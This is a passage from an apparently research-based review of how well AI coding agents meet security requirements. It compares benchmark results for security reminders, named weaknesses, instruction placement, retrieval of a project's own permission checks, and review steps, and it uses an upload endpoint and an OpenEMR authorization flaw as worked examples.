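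This fits the finding that the type of requirement matters more than the number. Unlike a requirement to use a database, a rule about which files to change doesn't add a component that can fail.

Many projects keep such rules in a standing instruction file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the length of this file from 25 to 500 lines and found no detectable effect on whether the agent followed one target instruction. However, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote in a session. This decline was not steady and appeared in only two of three tasks, but a fall of that size per function would take compliance from 95% to about 91% after ten functions. The target instruction was deliberately trivial, so the results could differ for a demanding security rule.

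A rule in a separate document may never reach the agent's context. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents that received no reminder opened a policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Automatic checks can enforce some of these rules without relying on the agent to read them.

### The missing test for implicit security requirements

None of these experiments both increases the number of explicit requirements and uses exploits to test whether the agent still meets unstated security requirements. *CIFE* (2025) includes security constraints on code, such as masking a password as it is typed, but states them in the prompt. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* compared code written with and without a whole set of security requirements. Including the set made the code more secure but somewhat less functional, and the number of requirements in it didn't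 vary. In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that explicit usability requests can lead to code that works but lacks unstated safeguards. They designed the requests to have this effect, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary requests.

Applying the results of Dente and colleagues to implicit security is therefore an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction. Four layers give an agent more places to forget an ownership check, and repairing a database takes effort that the agent might otherwise spend on security. But an ORM normally keeps user input separate from database commands, so requiring one could prevent SQL injection. The architecture could also help by giving permission checks an obvious place.

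The functional tests can't settle this, but a tester could add an attack to the existing tasks. The tester would log in as a second user, try to delete the first user's article, and check whether it is still there. This attack works at all four levels. SQL injection would be a poor choice for this comparison, because a level 0 program that keeps its articles in memory has no SQL to attack. More programs would then be vulnerable at level 2 than at level 0, even if the agent's attention to security had not changed.

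The test also needs a condition that adds requirements without adding components, such as five style rules at level 0. If the share of working code that is secure also falls in that condition, the number of requirements is a plausible cause. If it falls only when the agent has to add a database, the extra work is the more likely explanation. BaxBench would suit the same experiment because its tasks also start from an interface description and come with exploits.

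## Writing security requirements into the task

The simplest way to fix an unstated requirement is to add it to the task. A developer can include a general reminder to write secure code, name a weakness to avoid, or describe behaviour that a test can check. In most experiments, reminders and named weaknesses increased the share of working code that was secure, but slightly reduced the share of code that worked. Part of that reduction comes from tests that fail code for being stricter than the tests allow.

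### Three instructions for the upload endpoint

The shortest addition to the developer's original request is a general reminder:

> Follow security best practices.

The developer could instead name the weaknesses:

> Avoid path traversal (CWE-22) and missing authorization (CWE-862).

Testable requirements take more work to write:

> - Choose the stored filename on the server, and never write outside `/srv/uploads`.
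> - Accept `.png` and `.jpg` files of up to 5 MB. Return 400 for other types and 413 for larger files.
> - Return 401 for uploads and downloads without a login.
> - Return 404 when a user requests another user's picture.

An agent given the reminder still has to work out which safeguards an upload needs. Naming the weakness narrows the possibilities but doesn't supply the project's rule. An agent told to avoid missing authorization might only require a login, which would still let every user read every picture.

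Yu and colleagues saw this happen on a task from OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. One method added general security advice, drawn from vulnerability databases, to the prompt. The models wrote code that either checked only for a login, which the attacker had, or required administrator rights, which locked out the clinician in the functional tests. Only one of 18 attempts was secure. The project required a specific permission to amend patient records, and general advice could not have revealed that requirement.

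A testable requirement also converts directly into a test:

```python
def test_pictures_are_private(alice, bob, photo):
    link = alice.post("/files", data={"file": photo}).json["url"]
    assert bob.get(link).status_code == 404
    assert alice.get(link).status_code == 200
```

Without the last line, an endpoint that refuses everyone would pass.

Writing a security requirement into the task only works if someone already knows the rule. Longer specifications can also make code fail more often, as Dente and colleagues found when extra requirements added components. A tester measuring whether agents neglect unstated safeguards has to leave those safeguards out of the prompt.

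### Gains and costs of reminders and named weaknesses

The table shows changes in percentage points. The secure shares follow from the published pass rates.

| Benchmark and model | Added instruction | Functional | Secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE-Bench, six models | General reminder | −1.8 | +1.3 | 22% → 25% |
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | General reminder | −1.5 | +10.0 | 65% → 78% |
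| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | Named weaknesses | −5.3 | +12.5 | 65% → 85% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Weaknesses the agent picks itself | −7.0 | +2.7 | 21% → 29% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Named weakness | −1.6 | +3.3 | 21% → 27% |

The general reminder helped far more on BaxBench than on CASE-Bench, probably because a model can guard against many of BaxBench's 13 types of web application weakness from general knowledge. On CASE-Bench, the security rule usually lies elsewhere in the project, and a reminder to be careful doesn't help much if the model can't see what the project requires. The models tested also differ, so this comparison is rough.

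CASE-Bench also shows how a reminder can make code less useful. The reminder lowered the share of correct but exploitable programs by 3.1 points but raised the share of secure programs by only 1.3 points. The share of broken programs rose by the other 1.8 points, and Yu and colleagues found that some of these rejected harmless input. The drop in exploitable programs and the rise in secure ones are both small enough to be chance.

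On BaxBench, naming the weaknesses in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's secure pass rate from 56.1% to 68.6%. The general reminder raised it to 66.1%, four fifths of that gain, with less than a third of the functional loss. The prompt that names weaknesses also relies on knowledge a real user lacks, because it lists exactly the weaknesses the tests check for and tells the model how to avoid them. BaxBench calls this prompt unrealistic and includes it only to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

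These BaxBench results come from single calls to the model with a short prompt, so little in the context could distract it. The model could write the missing safeguards but often left them out until the prompt mentioned security. This is more consistent with models never considering some safeguards than with a crowded context causing the omissions.

The SusVibes baseline already included a general security reminder, so the benchmark's results show what more specific hints add. Zhao and colleagues tried two such hints. One named the type of weakness that the task's security tests target. The other listed every weakness type in the benchmark and had the agent choose the relevant ones before coding.

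The agent chose 7.2 weakness types per task on average, although a task targets only 1.1. Its choices still included only 67% of the targeted types where the code turned out secure, and 56% where it worked but was insecure. Guarding against several irrelevant weaknesses may explain why this method reduced functionality the most. Some solutions that had been secure stopped working, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent focused on security and overlooked functional requirements or edge cases.

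Even when the prompt named the right weakness, 73% of the working solutions failed the security tests. An agent can know the type of weakness and still miss where it occurs. In the Django password task, for example, an agent warned about timing leaks still has to notice that the code takes a faster path for accounts without a usable password.

The gains on SusVibes are also small. Across its 186 tasks, each hint added five or six secure solutions, while one hint led to 13 fewer working solutions and the other to three fewer. Repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by that much, so the ranking of the two hints is unreliable.

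### Supplying requirements when the agent writes the code

Developers can't state requirements they don't know about. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, from October 2026, tests a tool that supplies them:

1. The agent sends the task description to a server that holds a catalogue of security requirements.
2. The server matches terms in the description to the catalogue and returns the requirements for an application of medium risk.
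3. The agent writes the code with those requirements available.

The study calls the requirements "governed" because the catalogue has fixed versions and every requirement has an identifier and a source. The server receives the task but not the tests. Some items it returns are only short names, such as "general validation of external input", so they are less specific than the testable requirements for the upload endpoint.

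The study used 59 Python tasks from DualGauge and the 28 scenarios of BaxBench. In one BaxBench run, a separate agent selected the requirements, and the model then wrote the program in a single call. The table shows how many of the working programs were also secure.

| Run | No security instruction | Governed requirements | Named weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualGauge, agent | 12 of 25 (48%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | Not tested |
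| BaxBench, single call | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 23 of 27 (85%) |
| BaxBench, agent with FastAPI | 16 of 23 (70%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| BaxBench, agent with Flask | 18 of 24 (75%) | 16 of 19 (84%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

The secure share rose in every run, but on BaxBench the number of programs that both worked and were secure hardly changed. The share rose mainly because there were fewer working programs that could be exploited. Some of the exploitable programs may have become secure while others stopped working.

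The study also compared the programs written for the same scenario with and without the requirements. In the single-call run, 17 scenarios had a complete security result both ways. In four of them, the program was exploitable only without the requirements, and there were no cases of the reverse. If the requirements had no effect, four changes would all go in the same direction 12.5% of the time.

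In DualGauge, the share of tasks passing every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but these passes include programs that don't work. In two tasks, the code did not run properly during testing, yet the language model that judges DualGauge's results marked it as passing every security test. The number of programs that passed both the security and functional tests rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

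BaxBench's 28 scenarios were too few to show reliably whether the requirements raised the secure pass rate. If they had raised it by 12.5 points, as naming weaknesses did in BaxBench's published results, the study would have had about a 14% chance of detecting the increase. By Kotawala's formula, with the same correlation of 0.3 as in the earlier example, an 80% chance would require about 160 tasks. The full BaxBench has 392 tasks, but they share the same 28 scenarios.

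The study has other limitations. Its author built the catalogue and the server, and no security expert has reviewed the catalogue's content. The agent attempted each task once per condition. The author also revised the agent's instructions during exploratory runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks.

A catalogue can also miss a weakness. One BaxBench scenario tests whether an attacker can stall the program with a slow regular expression (a text-matching pattern). None of the 41 requirements the server returned addressed this, and the resulting program failed the test, while the program written with the weakness named in the task passed.

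### Why part of the cost comes from the tests

In the single-call run, the governed requirements led to six functional failures on scenarios where the model had succeeded without them. Two were ordinary mistakes: a validator that rejected every valid expression and a call to a library that wasn't installed. In the other four, the program was stricter than the task demanded:

- It refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied.
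- It rejected an unknown field in a request.
- It required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`.
- It rejected a request that didn't state its content type.

The unknown field appeared in a login scenario. The specification lists two fields for the login request, email and password, but the test also sends the user's name. The model wrote code like this:

```python
class LoginRequest(BaseModel):
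    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")
    email: EmailStr
    password: str
```

The `extra="forbid"` setting rejects any field that isn't listed, so a valid user could not log in. One of the security tests logs in the same way, so it ended without a result. The benchmark counted the program as broken even though it followed the written specification.

A similar pattern appeared on DualGauge. Of the 23 tasks that passed every security test only when the requirements were included, 17 failed at least one functional test. The study attributes seven of these failures to code that enforced a requirement the test didn't expect, four to details the task never stated, four to problems running the code, and only two to defects in the code itself. One person made these judgements after seeing the results.

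To see how much the test values mattered, the study reran the agents' BaxBench programs with longer passwords and secrets and with card numbers that pass the standard checksum. With the original values, 16 FastAPI programs written under the governed requirements were working and secure, compared with 17 written without them. With the new values, the counts were 20 and 17. For Flask, the counts went from 17 and 19 to 19 each. The programs were the same, so the changes came entirely from the tests. But the author chose the new values after seeing which programs had failed, and neither comparison is statistically significant.

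Tests can also miss benefits. In the single-call run, 16 of the 28 programs written with governed requirements contained some form of rate or resource limit, and none of those written without those requirements did, but no test checked for such limits. On one DualGauge task, the judge passed both the original program and the stricter version, although a hostile input kept the original running until the harness stopped it after 60 seconds, while the stricter version rejected the input almost immediately.

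Some of the lost functionality is real, however. The upload requirements above accept `.png` and `.jpg`, so an endpoint that follows them rejects `photo.jpeg`. If users have such files, the requirement is bad and a functional test that uploads one should fail. The test is wrong only if the task is meant to allow just those two extensions. A tester should settle such questions before running the agent and use the same inputs in every condition. Stating what the code must continue to accept, as the upload requirements do with their size limit, also helps because the agent doesn't have to guess how strict to be.

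### Where to put the instruction

Rawal and colleagues tested different placements for a short security policy in the MT-Sec conversations that build up a program over three turns. The policy described each task's likely vulnerability, its risks and ways to avoid it. They put it in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the conversation), the first turn, the final turn, or every turn.

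| Secure pass rate | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 30.6% | 31.0% | 26.7% | 26.0% |
| System prompt | 32.4% | 33.0% | 28.9% | 24.1% |
| First turn | 33.9% | 31.4% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Final turn | 35.5% | 34.8% | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Every turn | 32.3% | 33.1% | 30.0% | 28.5% |
| Single request, no policy | 49.4% | 48.4% | 42.7% | 39.8% |

Putting the policy in the final turn worked best for the three OpenAI models, but for DeepSeek-V3 it was slightly worse than having no policy. With 792 conversations, a difference of two points between placements could easily be chance. The gain of nearly five points for o4-mini is less likely to be chance, but the model's best score was still far below its score on a single request without a policy.

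Stating a security requirement in the final turn may work well because the dangerous part of the program is often added then. For instance, a policy about untrusted arguments has little effect on the function that runs system commands until later requests add arguments. Similarly, a developer who starts the upload endpoint with a fixed `logo.png` should repeat the filename rule when asking for user uploads.

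Repeating the policy in every turn sometimes caused new errors. In one conversation, o4-mini had to write a function that signs messages with a secure hashing algorithm. Its first version correctly listed the secure algorithms. When the second turn repeated the policy, the model rewrote this working code to load algorithms dynamically. The third version tried to load an algorithm that Python's library doesn't contain, and the program crashed. When the policy appeared only in the final turn, the model's code passed every test.

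A model may not follow a requirement even when the final request states it clearly. On a related task, the small model Qwen3-8B was told in the last request to raise an error for insecure algorithms, but it listed some of them as supported and left out the check. With reasoning switched on, the same model listed supported and insecure algorithms separately before coding, and its program passed.

### Does a long context dilute a reminder?

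Chen and colleagues, who released SecureVibeBench (originally named SecureAgentBench), found that an explicit security reminder did not make agents' code more secure. They conjecture that long system prompts and conversation histories make it hard for agents to attend to one sentence in the request. This applies the crowded-context hypothesis to a stated instruction instead of an implicit one.

Other results show that a reminder can be weak even without dilution. The CASE-Bench reminder gained only 1.3 points, although the models had no conversation history or tool output in their context. A reminder can also work when an agent's context is much fuller, as one did for GPT-5.6 Sol in the C/C++ experiment by Sun and colleagues.

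The reminder might have failed on SecureVibeBench for other reasons. The tasks involve memory errors in large C and C++ projects, and a general reminder to be careful doesn't specify which length to check. A more cautious agent might also spend more steps on inspection and run out before it finishes. Two of the agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, had a limit of 75 steps.

MT-Sec's placement results only partly fit dilution. o3 gained 0.3 points with the policy in the first turn and 3.7 with it in the final turn, but DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern. The conversations are also short, and the policy may have been more relevant at the end.

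Testing the conjecture requires changing the reminder and the context separately. In an invented example, each number is the secure pass rate for the same tasks:

| | No reminder | Reminder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Long context | 38% | 41% | 3 points |

The conjecture predicts that the gain shrinks as the context grows, here by seven points. A low secure pass rate in the long context wouldn't be enough to support the conjecture, because the context could lower both columns equally. Since the shrinkage is a difference between two gains, detecting it takes roughly twice as many tasks as detecting a seven-point gain in one context.

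Two more conditions would help explain a smaller gain. One repeats the reminder just before the agent writes the code, which should restore the gain if the agent had lost track of it. The other replaces the reminder with a testable requirement at the same early position. If that works in the long context and the reminder doesn't, vagueness is at least part of the problem. The tester should also count the runs that hit a limit and save the prompt sent to the model, to check that no summary has removed the reminder.

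Irrelevant code is a good first choice for lengthening the context because it doesn't contain competing instructions or insecure examples. A second version could use a real session history, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues had in mind but changes more than the context's length.

### Security rules in instruction files

Many developers put standing rules in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness adds to the prompt, so they don't have to remember to include the rules in every request. But there is little direct evidence that security rules in these files make code harder to exploit. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that most such files don't cover security.

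The closest evidence on security comes from MT-Sec's system prompt condition, which, like an instruction file, supplies instructions before the work begins. Putting the security policy in the system prompt raised scores by about two points for the OpenAI models and lowered them by 1.8 for DeepSeek-V3. A real instruction file would probably do no better per rule, because it has to cover many tasks, while each MT-Sec policy described the vulnerability in its specific task.

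An agent may not see all of a long rule file. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, the server's response was 45,000 to 76,000 characters long. In 41 of the 59 DualGauge sessions, Claude Code saved the response to a separate file and read only part of it. A study cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found that agents rarely open a separate policy document without a reminder.

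File length alone may matter less for rules that do reach the context, since *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* found that it had no detectable effect on compliance with a trivial rule. Putting a rule in a file, rather than only in the conversation, also lets the agent reread it after a summary has dropped the original message.

A reasonable approach is therefore to keep the file short and limit it to rules that apply throughout the project, such as "users can read only their own files". The developer can repeat a rule in the requests that need it. To find out whether the file helps, a tester could run the same tasks with its security rules and with neutral rules of the same length in their place, then run exploit tests on the resulting programs. Repeating the comparison late in a long session would show whether any benefit lasts.

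## Giving the agent the project's own safeguards

A developer who doesn't know a security rule can't write it into the task, but the project's code often contains the rule already. Another remedy is to put that code in the agent's context. When Yu and colleagues gave models the safeguards that experts had labelled for each task, the secure pass rate rose from 12.6% to 24.8%. Ordinary ways of selecting context achieved much less, and agents that did their own searching usually missed the safeguards.

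### Why searching for similar code misses safeguards

Suppose the project with the upload endpoint lets users share albums, and one module defines who can see what:

```python
# access/rules.py
def can_view(user, item):
    return item.owner_id == user.id or user.id in item.album.guests
```

An older module serves invoices to anyone with a login:

```python
# billing/files.py
@app.get("/invoices/<name>")
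@login_required
def invoice(name):
    return send_from_directory(INVOICES, name)
```

The developer now asks for an endpoint that returns a stored picture. A similarity-based retrieval tool compares the request and the open file with the rest of the project, by shared words or approximate meaning, and adds the closest matches to the context. The invoice handler matches almost line for line, but `can_view` ranks far lower because it mentions no files, addresses or downloads. Yu and colleagues suggest that, in general, these searches capture what the code does but not which policy limits it.

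General security knowledge can't supply the missing rule either, as the earlier task from the medical records system OpenEMR showed. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke et al., 2026) gives the example of a handler that returns any invoice to any logged-in user. This is a vulnerability if invoices belong to accounts, but correct if they are shared documents. The access check may also be far from the handler. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) reports that applications put it in places such as services, annotations and code that runs before the handler.

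Relying on similarity works only if the similar code happens to be secure, as it was for the GIF reader. OSV's *OpenEMR's Missing Authorization in show-signature.php Allows Portal Patients to Read Staff Signatures* (2026) describes two signature endpoints in OpenEMR. The developers had secured the one that saves signatures but not the one that reads them. An agent writing a third signature endpoint could copy either.

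### Thirteen ways to select context

Yu and colleagues compared 13 methods on CASE-Bench, each of which could add up to 8,000 tokens to the file that the model had to complete. Eleven aim to produce working code. Some of these search for similar code, some follow imports, some write a draft and use it to search again, and two let a coding agent choose what to add. The other two aim to make the code secure. The table shows some of the methods, with the labelled safeguards for comparison.

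| Added context | Functional | Secure | Change in secure, points | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 12.6% | – | 22% |
| Code with similar wording | 60.3% | 11.5% | −1.1 | 19% |
| Several kinds of search combined | 65.1% | 14.9% | +2.3 | 23% |
| Code chosen by Claude Code | 63.8% | 16.3% | +3.7 | 26% |
| Outside security knowledge | 58.8% | 16.8% | +4.2 | 29% |
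| Path from untrusted input to sensitive operation | 61.2% | 18.1% | +5.5 | 30% |
| Labelled safeguards and attack path | 62.3% | 24.8% | +12.2 | 40% |

The 11 function-oriented methods changed the functional pass rate by −4.8 to +8.2 points and the secure pass rate by −1.1 to +3.7 points. None of the changes in the secure pass rate was statistically significant. The combined search produced the most working code, but 72% of the additional working code was exploitable.

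*Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) introduced CodeGuarder, the method that supplies the outside security knowledge. Its gain could be chance (p = 0.07), while the evidence for a gain from tracing input is stronger (p = 0.006). However, neither method was significantly better than a general security reminder or irrelevant security-themed code, so the evidence that they add anything beyond these is weaker than it looks in the table.

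The last row is better read as a target than as a method a developer could use, because experts who knew each vulnerability selected the code. Tracing achieved about 45% of that row's gain. Even with the labelled safeguards, 60% of the working programs were exploitable.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealSec-bench*, got less encouraging results on 105 Java tasks. Retrieval improved functionality but barely changed security, and retrieval that followed data flow often did worse than plain text search. They suggest that the data-flow method left out helper functions and class definitions that the code needed to compile. But the best secure pass rate with any retrieval method was 7.6%, or eight tasks, compared with at most six without retrieval. Differences that small are weak evidence about which method is better. In addition, more than half of the tasks concerned log injection, where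 a project-specific rule probably matters less than it does for permissions.

### How source-to-sink tracing works

A source is a value that an attacker can control, such as a filename in a web address. A sink is an operation that could do harm with it, such as reading a file or writing to a database. *Dataflow-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Repository-Level Code Completion* (2024) proposed using data flow to find the background code that a model needs, instead of retrieving similar snippets. Yu and colleagues adapted the idea to security:

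1. Find the untrusted values that reach the missing code and the sensitive operations that depend on its result.
2. Collect the paths between them, up to two function calls away, along with their guards. A guard is a condition that decides whether execution reaches the operation.
3. In a web application, link each endpoint to the forms that call it. Recognise guards by what they do, such as ending the request when a permission check fails, so that the tool can find a project's own functions without a hand-written list.
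4. Put the shortest paths first, and put each path's guards before the rest of its code.
5. If there is no path, add nothing.

For the picture endpoint, the third step could lead back to the album page that links to the pictures. If that page calls `can_view` before it shows anything, the model gets both the rule and an example of its use.

The guards provide most of the benefit. Removing them from the traced code reduced its gain from 6.0 points to 1.2 on the three models used for this test. The full method added 4,100 tokens on average, about half as many as most similarity searches, but it needs program-analysis tools that support the project's language.

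### Which safeguards matter, and for which weaknesses

Yu and colleagues also removed one kind of safeguard at a time from the labelled context:

| Safeguard removed | Change in secure pass rate |
|---|---|
| Project function that does the operation safely | −8.1 points |
| Validators | −6.7 points |
| Policy, the code that defines what is allowed | −5.2 points |
| What a function expects its callers to have done | −3.9 points |

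The context's length doesn't explain these losses, because replacing the safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length still led to losses of 3.6 to 7.7 points. Conversely, adding the missing safeguards to the best function-oriented context raised the secure pass rate by 5.9 points.

Giving a safeguard a neutral name throughout the project lowered scores by 3.1 points, so models seem to recognise some safeguards by names such as `check_permission`. The drop was 4.6 points on web tasks and only 1.2 on memory-safety tasks.

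How much each method helped depended on the type of weakness. The table shows secure pass rates:

| Weakness | No added context | Chosen by Claude Code | Outside knowledge | Source-to-sink tracing | Labelled safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety, 65 tasks | 16.2% | 21.4% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| Injection, 42 tasks | 13.4% | 16.8% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 28.0% |
| Access control, 25 tasks | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 17.6% |

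For memory safety, general advice did slightly better than tracing. A length check looks much the same in any project, so a model can apply one learned elsewhere. For access control, the results in the first three columns are almost equally bad. Only tracing and the labelled safeguards, which both target the project's own checks, made much difference. Across six models and three attempts per task, tracing raised the number of secure access-control programs from about 9 to 42 out of 450. The 450 programs cover only 25 tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

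Removing only the policy lowered performance on access-control tasks by 11.3 points, so finding the project's permission rule is probably more useful for least privilege than adding more code or advice.

### What agents searched for

An agent could in principle find the safeguards itself. Yu and colleagues tested this in 1,305 runs with Claude Code and with SWE-agent using two models. The agents could explore and run the whole project but edit only the missing region.

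Of the agents' search queries, 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. The security share rose only to 13% when it included queries that had a security purpose but used other words. The agents saw the relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks whose project contained an insecure exemplar, they saw such an exemplar in 43% to 51% of runs.

The agents read 16 to 26 times as much project code as an 8,000-token context holds. Compared with the best function-oriented retrieval for the same model, their rate of working code was 2.7 to 7.1 points higher, but their secure pass rate differed by only −1.3 to +0.5 points. Each run also cost 12 to 18 times as much.

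These searches fit the rival explanation described earlier, that agents never consider many safeguards.

### Seeing a safeguard without using it

In 41% of the runs where an agent saw the safeguard, it neither called it nor wrote an equivalent check.

| What happened in the run | Secure pass rate |
|---|---|
| The agent never saw the safeguard | 12.7% |
| It saw the safeguard but did not use it | 15.8% |
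| It saw the safeguard and used it | 34.5% |

Together, these figures mean that agents both saw and used a safeguard in only about 18% of all runs. The difference between the rows may partly reflect easier tasks, because a safeguard that is easy to find may also be easy to apply. In 81% of the runs where agents saw a safeguard, they saw it before their first edit, so they probably didn't find the safeguards mostly while checking finished code.

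Some of the 41% could be cases where the agent had lost the safeguard from its context rather than ignored it. Yu and colleagues can't separate the two because they did not record whether the safeguard was still in context at the agent's final edit. *ContextBench* (2026) found a similar loss in ordinary bug fixing, so the problem isn't specific to security. Agents had to list the code they considered essential before submitting a fix, and their lists left out 18% to 44% of the relevant code they had inspected, depending on the model.

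Better retrieval reduced one kind of failure but increased another. Failures with no suitable safeguard in context fell from 20.6 per 100 programs with function-oriented methods to 12.3 with security-oriented methods. Failures where the model didn't use a safeguard or used it wrongly rose from 10.7 to 21.3 per 100.

A wrongly used check can look convincing. Yang, Kang and colleagues found one in a business-intelligence platform, where users can delete their own access tokens. The code asked the right permission function whether the user could delete the token, but described the token with the user's own identity instead of reading its owner from the database. The function therefore approved everyone. The same mistake in the picture endpoint would look like this:

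```python
item = Picture(name=name, owner_id=current_user.id)   # not read from the database
if not can_view(current_user, item):
    abort(404)
return send_from_directory(UPLOADS, name)
```

Yang, Kang and colleagues give four conditions for a valid check. It must concern the logged-in user, concern the object the request will access, stop the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. Permission to read a picture, for example, shouldn't be enough to delete it. The check also has to come before the operation takes effect.

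Code that uses one safeguard can still lack another. In a case from *SecProbe* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on security vulnerabilities, the code kept requests inside the correct folder but served the folder's files to unregistered callers.

### OpenEMR: from a missing permission check to an exploit

The earlier OpenEMR task shows how all these problems can combine. An amendment is a requested correction to a patient's record, and the page `add_edit_amendments.php` saves it. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-2732* (2022) lists the vulnerability as missing authorization in OpenEMR versions before 7.0.0.1, with a severity of 8.3 out of 10.

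OpenEMR already had the right rule, but in a different file. On the patient's summary page, `demographics.php`, it controlled a panel:

```php
'auth' => AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment', '', 'write'),
```

The page that wrote to the database did not apply this rule. According to the original report, which Vulners reproduces, a user without the permission could bypass the panel on the other page by sending a request directly to this one. If the request left `amendment_id` empty, the server created an amendment, and if it contained an existing number, such as 590, the server changed that amendment.

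The repaired file, *Add/Edit Amendments* by Bandaru and Miller, starts with a check. In simplified form:

```php
if (!AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment')) {
    show_unauthorized_page();
    exit;
}
```

It then checks for permission to add before inserting a new amendment, and for permission to edit before updating an old one.

A model completing the vulnerable version had several misleading examples nearby. Further down the same file, a check for a different permission only decided whether the form was read-only. The pages for listing and printing amendments had no permission check, although the repaired versions, *List Amendments* and *Print Amendments*, have one.

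| Added context | Secure programs out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Function-oriented methods | At most 3 each |
| Outside security knowledge | 1 |
| Source-to-sink tracing | 6 |
| Labelled safeguards | 12 |

Similarity searches favoured the unchecked pages, and the models copied them. Claude Code also selected `demographics.php` but placed it after those pages, and only three of the programs were secure. Tracing the request from its form to the database write retrieved the permission check. One task can't establish which method is best.

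With the labelled safeguards in context, in four of the six failures the code checked the right permission, but only after the program had processed the request. The patient's record has already changed by the time the "unauthorized" page appears.

### A procedure for selecting context

These results support a five-step procedure, although nobody has tested all five steps together in a coding agent.

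| Step | For the picture endpoint | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Locate the sensitive operation | `send_from_directory` reads a file | Steps 1 to 3 as one automated method, in single prompts |
| 2. Trace its input | `name` comes from the web address | Same |
| 3. Retrieve the guards | `can_view`, and a page that calls it correctly | Same, plus removing and adding safeguards |
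| 4. Screen the examples | Leave out the invoice handler | Only the harm from insecure examples, not screening |
| 5. Place the guard away from the middle | Repeat `can_view` just before the request to write code | The guard's position in single prompts, but not repeating it |

The trace in step 2 should continue beyond the new code. On tasks where the original fix changed several files, 14% of the exploitable programs had guards in the new code but relied on an unchecked value from outside it.

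For step 4, Yu and colleagues suggest static analysis, since a tool only has to flag a suspicious example, not prove that it is vulnerable. Their own queries missed 17% of known vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of repaired ones. Those error rates might be acceptable for injection or memory errors, but static analysis probably won't work for permissions. Duarte and colleagues ran two popular static analysers on 30 known access-control vulnerabilities, and neither found any. Removing a bad example is also safer than labelling it, because Huang and colleagues found that tagging code as vulnerable made little difference. A developer can't easily hide a file from an agent that explores the project, so repairing the file or naming a secure example to follow may be more practical.

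Step 5 matters mainly in long contexts, where a guard was less effective in the middle. Having the agent reread the guard immediately before its edit might help, but this is inferred from the position test.

A developer without tracing tools could ask the agent to carry out the first three steps:

> Before editing, find where the project decides who can view a picture. List those checks and the code that calls them. Apply the same rule in the new endpoint before it opens the file.

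Indirect evidence suggests that this kind of direction helps. Duarte and colleagues had agents map an application's addresses to the code and guards behind them, then examine each address separately. The agents found 19 of the 30 vulnerabilities, while an agent using the same model without this procedure found three. But those agents were auditing finished code, and an agent writing new code might find the rule and still not use it.

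A tester could compare the instruction with one of equal length that asks the agent to find and list functional code instead. The results should include how often the agent saw the safeguard, how often it used the safeguard, and how often the exploit failed. If the agent sees the safeguard more often but the other two results don't improve, it needs help applying the safeguard rather than finding it.

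## Checking and repairing code before it is accepted

An agent can leave out a safeguard even when its context describes it, so its code needs checking before the project accepts it. The usual check is functional tests, which vulnerable code often passes. Writing attack tests in advance and adding a separate security review both produced more code that worked and was secure, though with newer models much of the gain came simply from code working more often. Restrictions outside the model can limit the damage from some mistakes these checks miss.

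### Vulnerable code that passes its tests

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, call such code a silent failure. They gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and got 1,030 usable results. Static analysis and a pattern search flagged 252 programs that had passed their functional checks, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as vulnerable. The last column of this table applies their three classes to the upload endpoint:

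| Class | What the agent did | Share of the 170 | Example in the upload endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a safeguard the task needed | 48.2% | Saves the file under the client's filename |
| Introduction | Added a vulnerability that wasn't there before | 30.6% | Writes a secret login key into the source code |
| Inadequacy | Wrote a safeguard that an attacker can get around | 21.2% | Compares file paths as plain text |

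Inadequacy is easy to miss in a review because the code visibly contains a defence. One agent in the study compared paths as text, which in the upload endpoint could look like this:

```python
path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join("/srv/uploads", f.filename))
if not path.startswith("/srv/uploads"):
    abort(400)
```

This rejects `../../app.py` but accepts `../uploads-private/cv.png`, because `/srv/uploads-private` begins with the same characters. A functional test that uploads `photo.png` never reaches the difference.

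The shares depend on what the search could find. Static analysis and pattern matching look for dangerous operations, so they would rarely flag a missing ownership check, and the true share of omissions is probably above 48.2%. The study also used an old model and ran no real exploits. Many of its prompts named the weakness to fix, so these agents often failed to meet a requirement they had been given.

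Having another agent review the code did not prevent these failures. Of the 170, 115 came from frameworks with several agents, and in 87 of those a reviewing agent let the vulnerability through. In one task, the planning agent left out the requirement to confine file paths to a safe folder, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the function was complete. But the study counts only vulnerabilities that got through, so it doesn't show how many others the reviewers stopped.

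### When functional tests make code less secure

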